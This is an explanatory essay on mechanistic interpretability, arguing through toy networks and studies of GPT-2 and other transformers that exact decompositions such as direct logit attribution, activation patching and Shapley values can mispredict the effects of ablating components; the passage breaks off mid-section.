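# When an exact decomposition of a neural network does not explain it

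## What a decomposition says and what an explanation must add

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design the training procedure, but, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they do not specify what the network learns. Training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does with an input. To learn what method the weights carry out, researchers have to work backwards from the weights and from the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it runs.

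Researchers usually reverse engineer a neural network by taking it apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: divide the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, then test the hypotheses. Researchers hope to find parts they can study separately, then combine what they learn to understand the whole network. By the paper's standard, understanding a network means knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. The paper also reports broad agreement that the correct way to divide a network remains an open problem.

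Many ways of dividing a neural network into parts are exact, meaning that the parts add up to the network's output, activations or weights with no error. Exactness doesn't prove that the parts are the right ones, because infinitely many other sums are also exact, and some of them give wrong predictions of what the network will do when someone changes it and runs it again.

### The parts of a transformer

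Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector, the embedding, is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer takes the stream as its input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, draw the consequence that the stream at any point is simply the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers:

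final stream = embedding + attention output 1 + MLP output 1 + attention output 2 + MLP output 2 + …

Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads that run in parallel. A head assigns a weight to each token up to and including the current one, uses these weights to mix information from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at the current position. The outputs of the heads in a layer also add up, so the sum over layers splits further into a sum over heads.

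An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, applies a nonlinear function to it, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Applying a nonlinear function to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each term and then adding. For example, ReLU(3 − 3) is 0, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−3) is 3.

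After the last layer, the model normalises the stream, which in many current models means dividing it by the typical size of its coordinates. It then multiplies the result by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. Normalisation complicates the sum because the divisor depends on the whole stream, so removing one part rescales all the others. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, hold the divisor at its value from the original run, which makes the logits an exact sum of contributions for that run.

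### Bases, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A vector's coordinates depend on the set of axes used to measure it, called a basis. An arrow five units long has the coordinates (3, 4) on one pair of axes and (5, 0) on a pair rotated to line up with the arrow. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. They therefore argue that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning one that the architecture or training singles out, though whether training singles one out anyway is disputed. Neurons do have a privileged basis, because the ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately and rotating those values beforehand would change the result.

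According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a privileged basis encourages features to line up with its axes. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes networks much harder to interpret than if each feature had its own neuron. Attention heads can also be polysemantic.

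One proposed cause is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, along directions that overlap. In the smallest case, one number stores two features, with positive values standing for the first and negative values for the second. When only one feature is present, a ReLU applied to the number recovers the first, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. When both are present, they partly cancel and the recovered values are wrong, which researchers call interference. For two features in one dimension, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU comes close to perfect recovery, while no linear decoder accounts for more than half of either feature's variance.

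Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because a rotation alone can produce them, as Shi and colleagues point out. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to both neurons' axes in a two-neuron layer. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features do not overlap, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would align each axis with one feature. Whether large language models use superposition is unsettled. Barez and colleagues list it among the field's core hypotheses, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether it is true or merely useful.

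### Ablation and activation patching

To find out what a component does, researchers intervene on it. In an ablation, they remove its contribution and rerun the model. In activation patching, they replace its activation with the value it had on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one MLP layer with the saved value, and measure how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Repeating this for each layer shows where the model processes the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where it processes the language.

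Copying activations from a run on the intact prompt into a run on an altered prompt tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

"Removing" a component can also mean several things, because something has to replace the component's output. Researchers may use zeros, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that zero is an arbitrary point that can push the model far from its usual activations, whereas averages and values from other inputs delete only what varies across the dataset and keep whatever is constant. The choice of metric and reference data also affects the result, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures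 in MambaVision* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, and papers often leave these choices implicit.

### Exact on what?

An exact decomposition is a set of parts that recombine to a model's original output, activations or weights with no error. A claim of exactness must state the range over which it holds, as a small network illustrates. The network's residual stream is a single number. Layer 1 adds 2 to it, and layer 2 then adds −ReLU(stream − 1). If the stream starts at 1, layer 1 raises it to 3, layer 2 adds −2, and the output is 1.

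The sum 1 = 1 + 2 − 2 is exact for one input. If the stream starts at 0, layer 2 adds −1 instead of −2, so those terms no longer apply. For real models, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs matrices that reproduce a model's output from its input embeddings for one prompt, and a new prompt needs new matrices. In tests on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the error was around a millionth of the output's variation, about as exact as computer arithmetic allows.

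Other decompositions are exact for every input in a stated set. The formula x + 2 − ReLU(x + 1) gives the small network's output for every x, provided one recomputes its terms for each x. The sum of layer outputs in the residual stream is exact in the same way for any text. The set can also be narrower. "The output is always 1" is true of the small network only when x is at least −1. At x = −2, for example, the output is 0, but someone who tested only positive inputs would not discover this.

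Finally, a decomposition can be exact in the weights. Layer 1's constant 2 can be written as 5 − 3, and a network that adds 5 and then subtracts 3 gives the same output on every input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple pieces, with an extra component to make up any remaining difference. They call components that sum to the original weights parameter-faithful. Such components match the original model on every input when all of them are present, but this doesn't establish what happens when some are removed, such as the 5 but not the −3. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also ask that few components should matter on any one input, that those few should suffice whichever of the others are removed, and that each component should be simple.

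An explanation must meet further requirements because requiring parts to add up to a vector does not determine what those parts are. Any vector can be written as a sum of ten parts by choosing nine at random and making the tenth the remainder. Even a poor approximation of an activation becomes an exact decomposition if the error is counted as a part. Stricter conditions can also leave many options. For example, requiring the parts to lie along perpendicular axes still allows any rotation of those axes. Checking for exactness can therefore reveal an arithmetic error, but it cannot help choose between two exact decompositions.

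### A correct sum with a wrong prediction

The parts 1, 2 and −2 are what the network's input and its two layers contribute when the stream starts at 1, so the split follows the architecture and is not arbitrary in that way. But reading the parts as a list of effects gives the wrong answer about what would happen without layer 1. Dropping the 2 from the sum leaves 1 − 2 = −1. Rerunning the network without layer 1 gives 1, because the stream reaches layer 2 at 1, ReLU(1 − 1) is 0, and layer 2 adds nothing.

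| Change to the network | Prediction from 1 + 2 − 2 | Output on rerunning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove layer 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Halve what layer 1 adds | 0 | 1 |
| Remove layer 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove both layers | 1 | 1 |
| Start the stream at 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum gives the wrong output whenever a change alters layer 2's input, because it treats −2 as a property of layer 2 alone. That number also depends on what came before, so in causal analysis it is an interaction term, which belongs to the two layers jointly. Describing layer 2 as capping the stream at 1 gives the right output in every row. On the original run the two descriptions are equally accurate, since both give 1.

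The sum gives the correct output, −1, if one removes layer 1 and forces layer 2 to keep adding −2. McGrath and colleagues call the resulting change in the output the direct effect of a component, meaning the effect that doesn't pass through other components. They distinguish it from the total effect, which includes every later adjustment. It is a mistake to read the direct effect from the sum and report it as the total effect. The measured effect also depends on the choice of ablation. Layer 1 adds 2 on every input, so replacing its output with its average would change nothing.

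This also happens in real models. McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct effect and the effect of ablating it in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using prompts about facts. They expected ablation to do at least as much damage as the direct effect indicated, because it should also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it did less. Some later attention layers contributed more after the ablation, and opposing contributions from later MLP layers shrank.

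*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) examines the second pattern more closely in a smaller model, a four-layer transformer. Six heads in the third layer remove about 90% of the output of one first-layer head in the median case. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from those six heads, 91% of it was still in the residual stream after the third layer, compared with 12% in a normal run. The cancellation was therefore a response to that output, just as layer 2's −2 is a response to layer 1's 2.

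Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such adjustments come from later components that oppose the signal all along, and that ablation only releases this opposition. Researchers have often described the adjustments as self-repair, in which later components switch on to compensate for a damaged one. Ahmad et al. gave four language models pairs of true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of its verdict. They then moved those neurons gradually from their normal value to their value on the opposite statement. A component that switches on after damage should stay flat and then rise, but most of the later components they tracked changed along a nearly straight line. Of the 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the settings in between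 fairly well.

In the small network, too, layer 2 adds −2t when layer 1's output is scaled by any factor t between 0 and 1. But Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of opposing components may differ elsewhere. The relationship also stops being linear once the neurons' values leave the range between the paired statements.

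### What would have happened otherwise

The interventionist view of explanation in philosophy of science, associated mainly with James Woodward, fits this difference between the sum and the cap. On this view, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, and an explanation must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain why, because he would not have become pregnant without them. Explanations can also hold over a wider or narrower range of interventions. For example, Hooke's law gives the force of a spring under many extensions, but not under one that breaks it.

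On this account, a decomposition of a neural network describes what happened in a particular run, but an explanation must also include what would happen if something were different and the range of changes over which that answer holds.

Networks suit this test unusually well. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a set of equations, one for each group of activations and one for the output. It treats zeroing a neuron or patching an activation as changing one equation while leaving the others as they were. Nobody can do that so cleanly to an economy or a brain. But this ease of intervention also raises an objection to the interventionist standard. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that, in a sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. With its weights and code, they can find the effect of any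 intervention by making the change and running the network. If predicting these effects correctly were enough to explain a network, a copy of the network would be its best explanation.

The copy contains nothing a person could grasp and reason with. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for simpler, higher-level algorithms that stay faithful to the network's lower-level details, and warn against "just-so" stories with no connection to its workings. Simplifying an explanation tends to make it less accurate under intervention, and "layer 2 caps the stream at 1" is both simple and accurate only because the network is so small.

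Researchers also disagree about whether a network has one correct set of parts. Sharkey and colleagues write of carving networks at their joints, which implies that networks have natural divisions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object that biology has no single correct level of description, and that cells, organs and whole organisms serve different inquiries. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Even if more than one decomposition is acceptable, predictions can still be wrong. One can count the small network's two layers as separate components or as a single component that contributes 0 when the stream starts at 1. Either choice may be convenient, but under both, removing layer 1 leaves the output at 1, so a prediction of −1 is wrong.

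## Adding up the contributions of attention heads

A transformer's final residual stream is the sum of its components' outputs, and the step from this stream to a logit is almost linear. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each attention head and MLP layer contributes to the logit of a particular next token, a method called direct logit attribution. The contributions add up exactly to the logit, but removing a head can change the logit by a very different amount from that head's contribution.

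### Splitting a logit

The model turns the final stream into logits with an unembedding matrix, which has one row for every possible next token. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final stream, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. The dot product of a row with a sum of vectors equals the sum of the separate dot products, so

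logit = row · embedding + row · (head 1 output) + … + row · (MLP 1 output) + …

with a further term for each constant (bias) vector, if the model has any.

Each head's contribution can be split further by source token. The head computes a value vector for each token, adds these up using its attention weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. With the attention weights held fixed, these steps are linear in the value vectors. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore write the head's contribution as one number per source token in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. For example, if a system message asks for English and the user asks for French, we can compute how much the user's words add to the logit of "Je" through each head.

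The final normalisation complicates this. In its common form, LayerNorm, it computes

normalised stream = scale × (stream − mean) / σ + shift

where σ is the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates, and the model learns the scale and the shift in training. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the scale are linear operations, so one can apply them to each component's output separately. The shift becomes one more term. Only the division by σ does not split in this way, which is why researchers hold σ at its value from the original run.

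When σ is held fixed, a component's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a stream has two coordinates, (3, 4), and a simplified normalisation divides the vector by its length, 5. Component A supplied (3, 0), component B supplied (0, 4), and the logit is the first coordinate after normalisation, 0.6. With the divisor fixed at 5, A contributes 0.6 and B contributes 0. But removing B leaves (3, 0), which has length 3, so the logit rises to 1 and B's effect is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

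Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this discrepancy in GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. They computed every attention head's contribution on 1,000 text sequences with σ held fixed. They then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recomputed σ, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. The two figures differed by 49% of the average size of the change. The test left the outputs of later heads and MLP layers unchanged, so the whole error comes from the final division by σ.

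They also eliminated the discrepancy by replacing σ with a constant in one normalisation layer after another, training the model a little further after each replacement, until none of the original divisions remained. This made predictions only slightly worse, but the resulting model is somewhat different and too confident in its predictions. The overconfidence seems to be partly due to a few neurons in the last MLP layer that have large output weights and change all logits by about the same amount. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a sum with σ held fixed gives these neurons almost no influence on the prediction. Yet replacing the activation of any of three such neurons with its average made GPT-2 medium's predictions worse, while doing so in the version without normalisation made no difference. These neurons lengthen the stream and so increase the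 divisor, which shrinks the contributions of all other components and makes the model less confident.

### Expanding a transformer into paths

Direct logit attribution starts from the activations on a given text. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues attempted something more ambitious, a sum whose parts come from the weights and so stay the same across texts. They worked with small transformers that had attention layers and no MLP layers, and they left out biases and normalisation. (Normalisation, they note, amounts to a variable rescaling of the terms.)

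A head has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output, but they only matter in pairs. The product of the query and key matrices is used to score how strongly the head should attend from one token to another, given their vectors. A separate product, of the output and value matrices, determines what the head adds to the stream when it attends to a token.

In a model with a single attention layer, multiplying everything out gives

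logits = U E (current token) + sum over heads and source tokens of [attention weight × U M E (source token)]

where E is the embedding matrix, U the unembedding matrix and M the head's output-value product. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". For each head, U M E is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. It doesn't depend on the text. If the head attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.5, the effect on the logits is the same in every sentence.

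The attention weights change with the text. Apart from the effects of position encoding, the query-key product also gives a fixed table of scores. But the model converts these scores into weights that sum to one, so an extra token takes weight away from the others. Elhage and colleagues handle this by imagining two runs of the model. The first records the attention weights and the second holds them fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. The two tables are exact for all texts, but the linear sum is exact only for texts that produce the recorded weights.

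For one-layer models this worked very well. The tables reduce each head to a long list of rules of the form "if *keep* came earlier and the current word is *in*, raise the score of *mind*". The rules also expose errors, which Elhage and colleagues often found in the weights. For example, a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one table selects the earlier word, the other selects the continuation, and neither covers all three words. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a model mostly copied tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare the resulting understanding to that of a large database. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has some 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to take in.

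Two-layer models can do something that no such list of rules captures, because second-layer heads work on the output of first-layer heads. The main discovery was the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose "Harry Potter" occurred earlier in a text that now ends in "Harry". A first-layer head has already copied information about each token to the position after it, so the stream at "Potter" records that "Harry" came before. A second-layer head attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one, in this case "Potter", and raises the logit of the token there. Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated several times, where knowledge of language is no help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

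They also checked the terms of the expansion that they had set aside, in which one head copies what another head has already copied. They reran the model with frozen attention weights and saved head outputs, and found that these terms mattered little in this model. A later correction to the paper reports a bug in the code behind one diagram. The corrected diagram shows somewhat more interaction between heads, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

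Induction heads show why the terms in the sum over heads can't be read as a list of each head's effects. Direct logit attribution credits "Potter" to the second-layer induction head. The first-layer head contributes by determining where the second-layer head attends, but its own term in the sum doesn't include that influence. On the mechanism Elhage and colleagues describe, removing the first-layer head would stop the induction head from attending to the right token, although someone relying on the terms would expect little to change.

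MLP layers stop the expansion almost entirely. Matrix products can still describe the paths from the tokens to the inputs of the first MLP layer's neurons, and from the last MLP layer's neurons to the logits. But each neuron applies a nonlinear function, which a product of matrices cannot represent. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many heads take MLP outputs as input, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that the method could account for less than the remaining third. *Logit Prisms* restores a linear sum by treating the nonlinear activations as constants, but the terms then again apply only to a single prompt.

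### Linear with respect to what?

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having "a deeply linear structure", and interpretability researchers often cite this to justify a method. John Hewitt objects to the phrase in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He grants that the stream is linear in the outputs of the earlier sublayers (attention and MLP layers), since it adds them up, each with a weight of 1, but he asks what that allows anyone to predict.

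The stream is not linear in a useful sense. If a researcher adds a vector v to it after some layer, the later stream does not change by v or by some simple function of v, because every later sublayer receives a different input. The MLP layers and the normalisation respond nonlinearly, and attention also brings in information from other positions. The new stream is still a sum with weights of 1, but it is a sum of different vectors. In the previous section's small network, layer 1 adds 2 and layer 2 cuts the stream back to 1. Adding 1 between the layers changes layer 2's term from −2 to −3 and leaves the output unchanged.

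Hewitt then points out that the same kind of sum exists for a network with no residual connections, where each layer's output replaces the previous one. The activation is a sum of the layer outputs with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on all earlier layers, so it is also "linear" in those outputs. If that is enough to make a transformer deeply linear, then every neural network is deeply linear.

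This comparison shows that being linear does not by itself make a sum informative, but the transformer's sum is still the more informative of the two. In a network without residual connections, earlier layers have a weight of 0 in the sum, so they contribute nothing directly to the output. In a transformer, each head's output is added unchanged to the final residual stream, so the head has a direct effect on the logits that can be calculated, although its total effect may be different.

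One of Hewitt's smaller points also depends on the model's design. He denies that an MLP layer adds a linear combination of its neurons' output vectors, because he places a normalisation step after the MLP. The models of Elhage and colleagues normalise the stream before each layer uses it, so the MLP layer in such models does add a linear combination of those vectors, although the coefficients are still nonlinear functions of the stream.

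Hewitt accepts that additive interventions often work. Researchers add "steering vectors" to the residual stream and get roughly the change in behaviour they wanted. He suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that use the stream additively, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that networks will learn such functions. He therefore wants researchers to judge each method by its results.

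Janiak and colleagues found a clear failure of head attribution in a four-layer model, where later heads erase most of what one first-layer head writes. They picked four tokens that this head's output happens to favour, including "bottom", and wrote prompts that make those tokens natural continuations. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model predicted "bottom", and attribution credited the first-layer head with a sizeable share of the model's preference for "bottom" over "top". When they replaced the head's input with activations from 300 unrelated texts, its share barely changed. The head favours "bottom" whatever the text is about, so its share doesn't explain how the model arrived at this answer. The same swap strongly affected four other heads that attribution had ranked as large contributors. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing across prompts with different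 correct answers, and using activation patching alongside attribution. They examined only one such head in one small model, so how often this happens elsewhere is an open question.

### Several computations in one head

A head's contribution may be calculated correctly and still not show what the head does. If one computation inside the head adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, the head's contribution is 0.

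There are good reasons to think that a single head can combine several computations. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) cites work on "successor heads", which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but also help to form acronyms, copy text and pick larger numbers. It also cites a study that failed to interpret more than 90% of GPT-2's heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that if a head does several jobs, ablating it shows that the head matters but not which job it was needed for. Some computations also span several heads, which is a separate difficulty.

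*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) splits the matrices of attention heads in GPT-2 small using the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures its input along one direction and produces a multiple of one output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. A head's query-key product in this model has 64 pieces. The paper splits MLP matrices the same way, then trains a mask to keep as few pieces as possible while preserving the model's predictions on a given task.

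| Task | Pieces removed | Agreement with the full model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two people receives an object | 91% | 77% |
| Continuing with a larger number | 95% | 33% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 97% | 86% |

A small fraction of the pieces was enough to preserve much of the model's behavior on two of the tasks, but on the number task the reduced model usually gave a different answer from the full model.

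In one head that earlier work had linked to the first task, they found pieces that respond to different things. One gives positive values to names (about 3.5 on average) and negative values to action words such as "went" and "gave" (about −4.4). Another responds to names wherever they occur, often more strongly at the first mention. A third responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of any text as to the other tokens. An attribution score for the whole head combines all these pieces into one number.

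This is evidence that the head contains several signals, but weaker evidence that it carries out exactly these three computations. The singular value decomposition is another exact sum, and its pieces are perpendicular by construction, whether or not the model's own computations are. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi acknowledge that they have no formal reason to treat the pieces as the model's subroutines, and that their masks don't show what each piece causes. They do report one direct intervention, on the pronoun task, in which rescaling the model's activity along particular directions reliably switched its answer between "he" and "she".

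A head that helps with several tasks does not necessarily do several things, because one general operation could have much the same effects as several specialised ones. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) identifies heads in the EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models that can improve translation across different languages and linguistic problems. The paper suggests that what each of these heads adds to the residual stream may have a common element in all these cases.

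### Narrowing a search

Direct logit attribution needs only one run of the model, so researchers can use it to choose which of a thousand heads to examine first. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses it this way on a transformer that fills in grids with the rows, columns and boxes of a Sudoku. Attribution suggested that certain heads each handle one region of the grid, lowering the logits of digits already present there and raising those of missing digits. The researchers then tested this hypothesis by ablation, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages. For a head that handles columns 4 to 6, the resulting measure of lost suppression was 1.43 logits in those columns and −0.17 in a control comparison.

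Zeng and colleagues provide a larger test, on prompts with conflicting instructions, such as a system message that requires at least ten sentences and a user request for fewer than five. Models should follow the system message, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only 6.8% of the time in the simplest version of the test. For the first token of the answer, Zeng and colleagues computed how much of each head's contribution came from the system's instruction and how much from the user's. In the heads where the user's share was larger, they multiplied the value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. With the attention weights unchanged, this scales the corresponding terms of the sum by the same factors.

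| Heads changed | Followed the system message |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| Selected by attribution | 83.5% |
| A random half | 58.6% |
| All except those selected | 5.4% |
| All | 83.9% |

The fourth row is the most informative, because it shows that the heads not selected by attribution were useless for this purpose. A random half presumably did fairly well because it included many of the selected heads. Changing every head worked as well as changing only the selected ones, so the selection did not improve compliance. It did reduce damage to the model's output, which lapsed into repetitive text in 0.29% of answers when all heads were changed and in 0.02% when only the selected heads were.

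Zeng and colleagues also tried a selection rule based on gradients, which estimates a head's effect through later layers as well as its direct effect. The heads selected this way gave 83.8%, so on this task ignoring the later layers did little harm to the choice of heads. They leave to future work whether the chosen heads form a stable mechanism for deciding between instructions.

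## Effects that belong to several components at once

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, is the most common benchmark for methods that search for circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a behaviour. In this task's circuit, removing some attention heads does almost no damage because other heads do the same job, while some heads are useless unless others are working too. Adding up the heads' separate effects therefore gives the wrong total.

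### Name movers and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They measured performance by the logit difference (the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John"), which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Several early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use this signal to keep later heads from attending to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to.

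Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages over sentences that contain three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. They picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout and called them backup name movers. They guess that the model learned this redundancy because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

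Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment on their own prompts. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. They also prove that measuring heads one at a time cannot solve this problem. A backup that is completely dormant in the intact model can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing, so no score built from these measurements can separate the two. Direct logit attribution cannot separate them either, because a dormant head contributes nothing to the logits.

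### What patching a clean run measures

To write activation patching in symbols, let a be the clean sentence and a′ the other sentence, such as one with three unrelated names. Let M be a head and M(a′) its activation on a′. Then Y(a, M(a′)) is the output, here the logit difference, when the model runs on a with M's activation replaced by M(a′). Y(a′, M(a)) is the output when the model runs on a′ with M's activation replaced by M(a), and Y(a) and Y(a′) are the outputs of the two ordinary runs.

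Most researchers patch the clean run and record how much the output falls:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The abbreviation stands for natural indirect effect, a term from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Patching in the other direction gives the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

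INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

so NIE = PIE + INT. (Definitions vary, and some authors use "natural indirect effect" for the quantity called PIE here.)

The algebra holds for any function of two variables. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies it to transformers. Every head has a bypass, consisting of the residual stream that runs past it and the other heads in its layer. Measuring PIE keeps the bypass at its values from a′, so only the change in M reaches the later layers, whereas measuring NIE gives the bypass its clean values. The interaction term, INT, is the amount by which M's effect depends on the bypass's values. Because every component has a bypass, any study that patches clean runs includes INT in its results, whether or not anyone calculates it.

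The total effect, Y(a) − Y(a′), also splits exactly into three parts: PIE, INT, and the effect of changing the bypass while M stays at its value from a′. PIE and NIE are equally real effects of the same change to M, measured with the bypass at different values.

### Two logic gates

Suppose that heads A and B each add 1 to the residual stream on the clean input and 0 on the other. If a later layer caps their sum at 1, the output is 1 when either head is on, which makes an OR gate. If a later neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1) instead, the output is 1 only when both heads are on, which makes an AND gate. Let M be head A, with B as its bypass.

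| | A | B | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y(a′) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NIE | | | 0 | 1 |
| PIE | | | 1 | 0 |
| INT | | | −1 | 1 |

The results for B are the same. Patching the clean run gives each head an effect of 0 in the OR gate, although together they produce the whole output. In the AND gate, it gives each head an effect of 1, which adds up to twice the actual change. PIE makes the opposite mistakes, giving each head an effect of 1 in the OR gate and 0 in the AND gate.

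Heimersheim and Nanda used AND and OR gates in 2024 to show that each direction of patching misses one kind of structure. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues used this result to build a search method. They searched for circuits by patching in both directions. They classed a connection as AND if it appeared only when they patched clean runs, as OR if it appeared only in the other direction, and as additive if it appeared in both. In the indirect-object circuit, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different functions.

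Their results also help explain why circuit searches can find different circuits each time. A search that patches clean runs needs only one connection from each OR gate, and which one it keeps can depend on the search order or the random starting point. Searching in both directions gave more consistent circuits. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the older ones.

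### An exact and fair split

The effects of A and B do not add up to the total in either gate, whichever way one patches. Shapley values, which come from game theory, always add up to the total. A part's Shapley value is how much the output rises when that part is switched on, averaged over every possible order of switching the parts on one at a time.

Two heads can join in two orders. In the OR gate, A adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. In the AND gate, A adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its value is again 0.5. B also gets 0.5 in both gates. In each gate, the shares add up to exactly 1, and the split is fair in the sense that interchangeable parts receive equal shares.

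The Shapley value gives each head 0.5 in both the OR gate and the AND gate, although the two mechanisms are opposites. It doesn't predict the effect of removing A in either case, since the output falls by 0 in the OR gate and by 1 in the AND gate. The output would fall by 0.5 only if each head independently added 0.5. For two parts, the Shapley value is the average of NIE and PIE, or PIE + INT/2, so it gives each part half of the interaction and doesn't show whether there was one.

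*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) explains that, with more parts, a part's Shapley value is the sum of all the interaction terms that include it, each divided by the number of parts in that interaction. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses such a split inside transformers, dividing a head's effect among its query, key and value. It runs the head on mixtures of clean and corrupted activations, and the three shares add up exactly to the head's total effect. But equal shares for query and key could mean that the effect requires both or that either one alone would produce it.

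### Writing out every interaction

The alternative to sharing out an interaction is to list it as a separate term. Let E be the fall in the output when someone ablates a set of parts from the clean run. For two parts,

E(A and B) = E(A) + E(B) + I(A, B)

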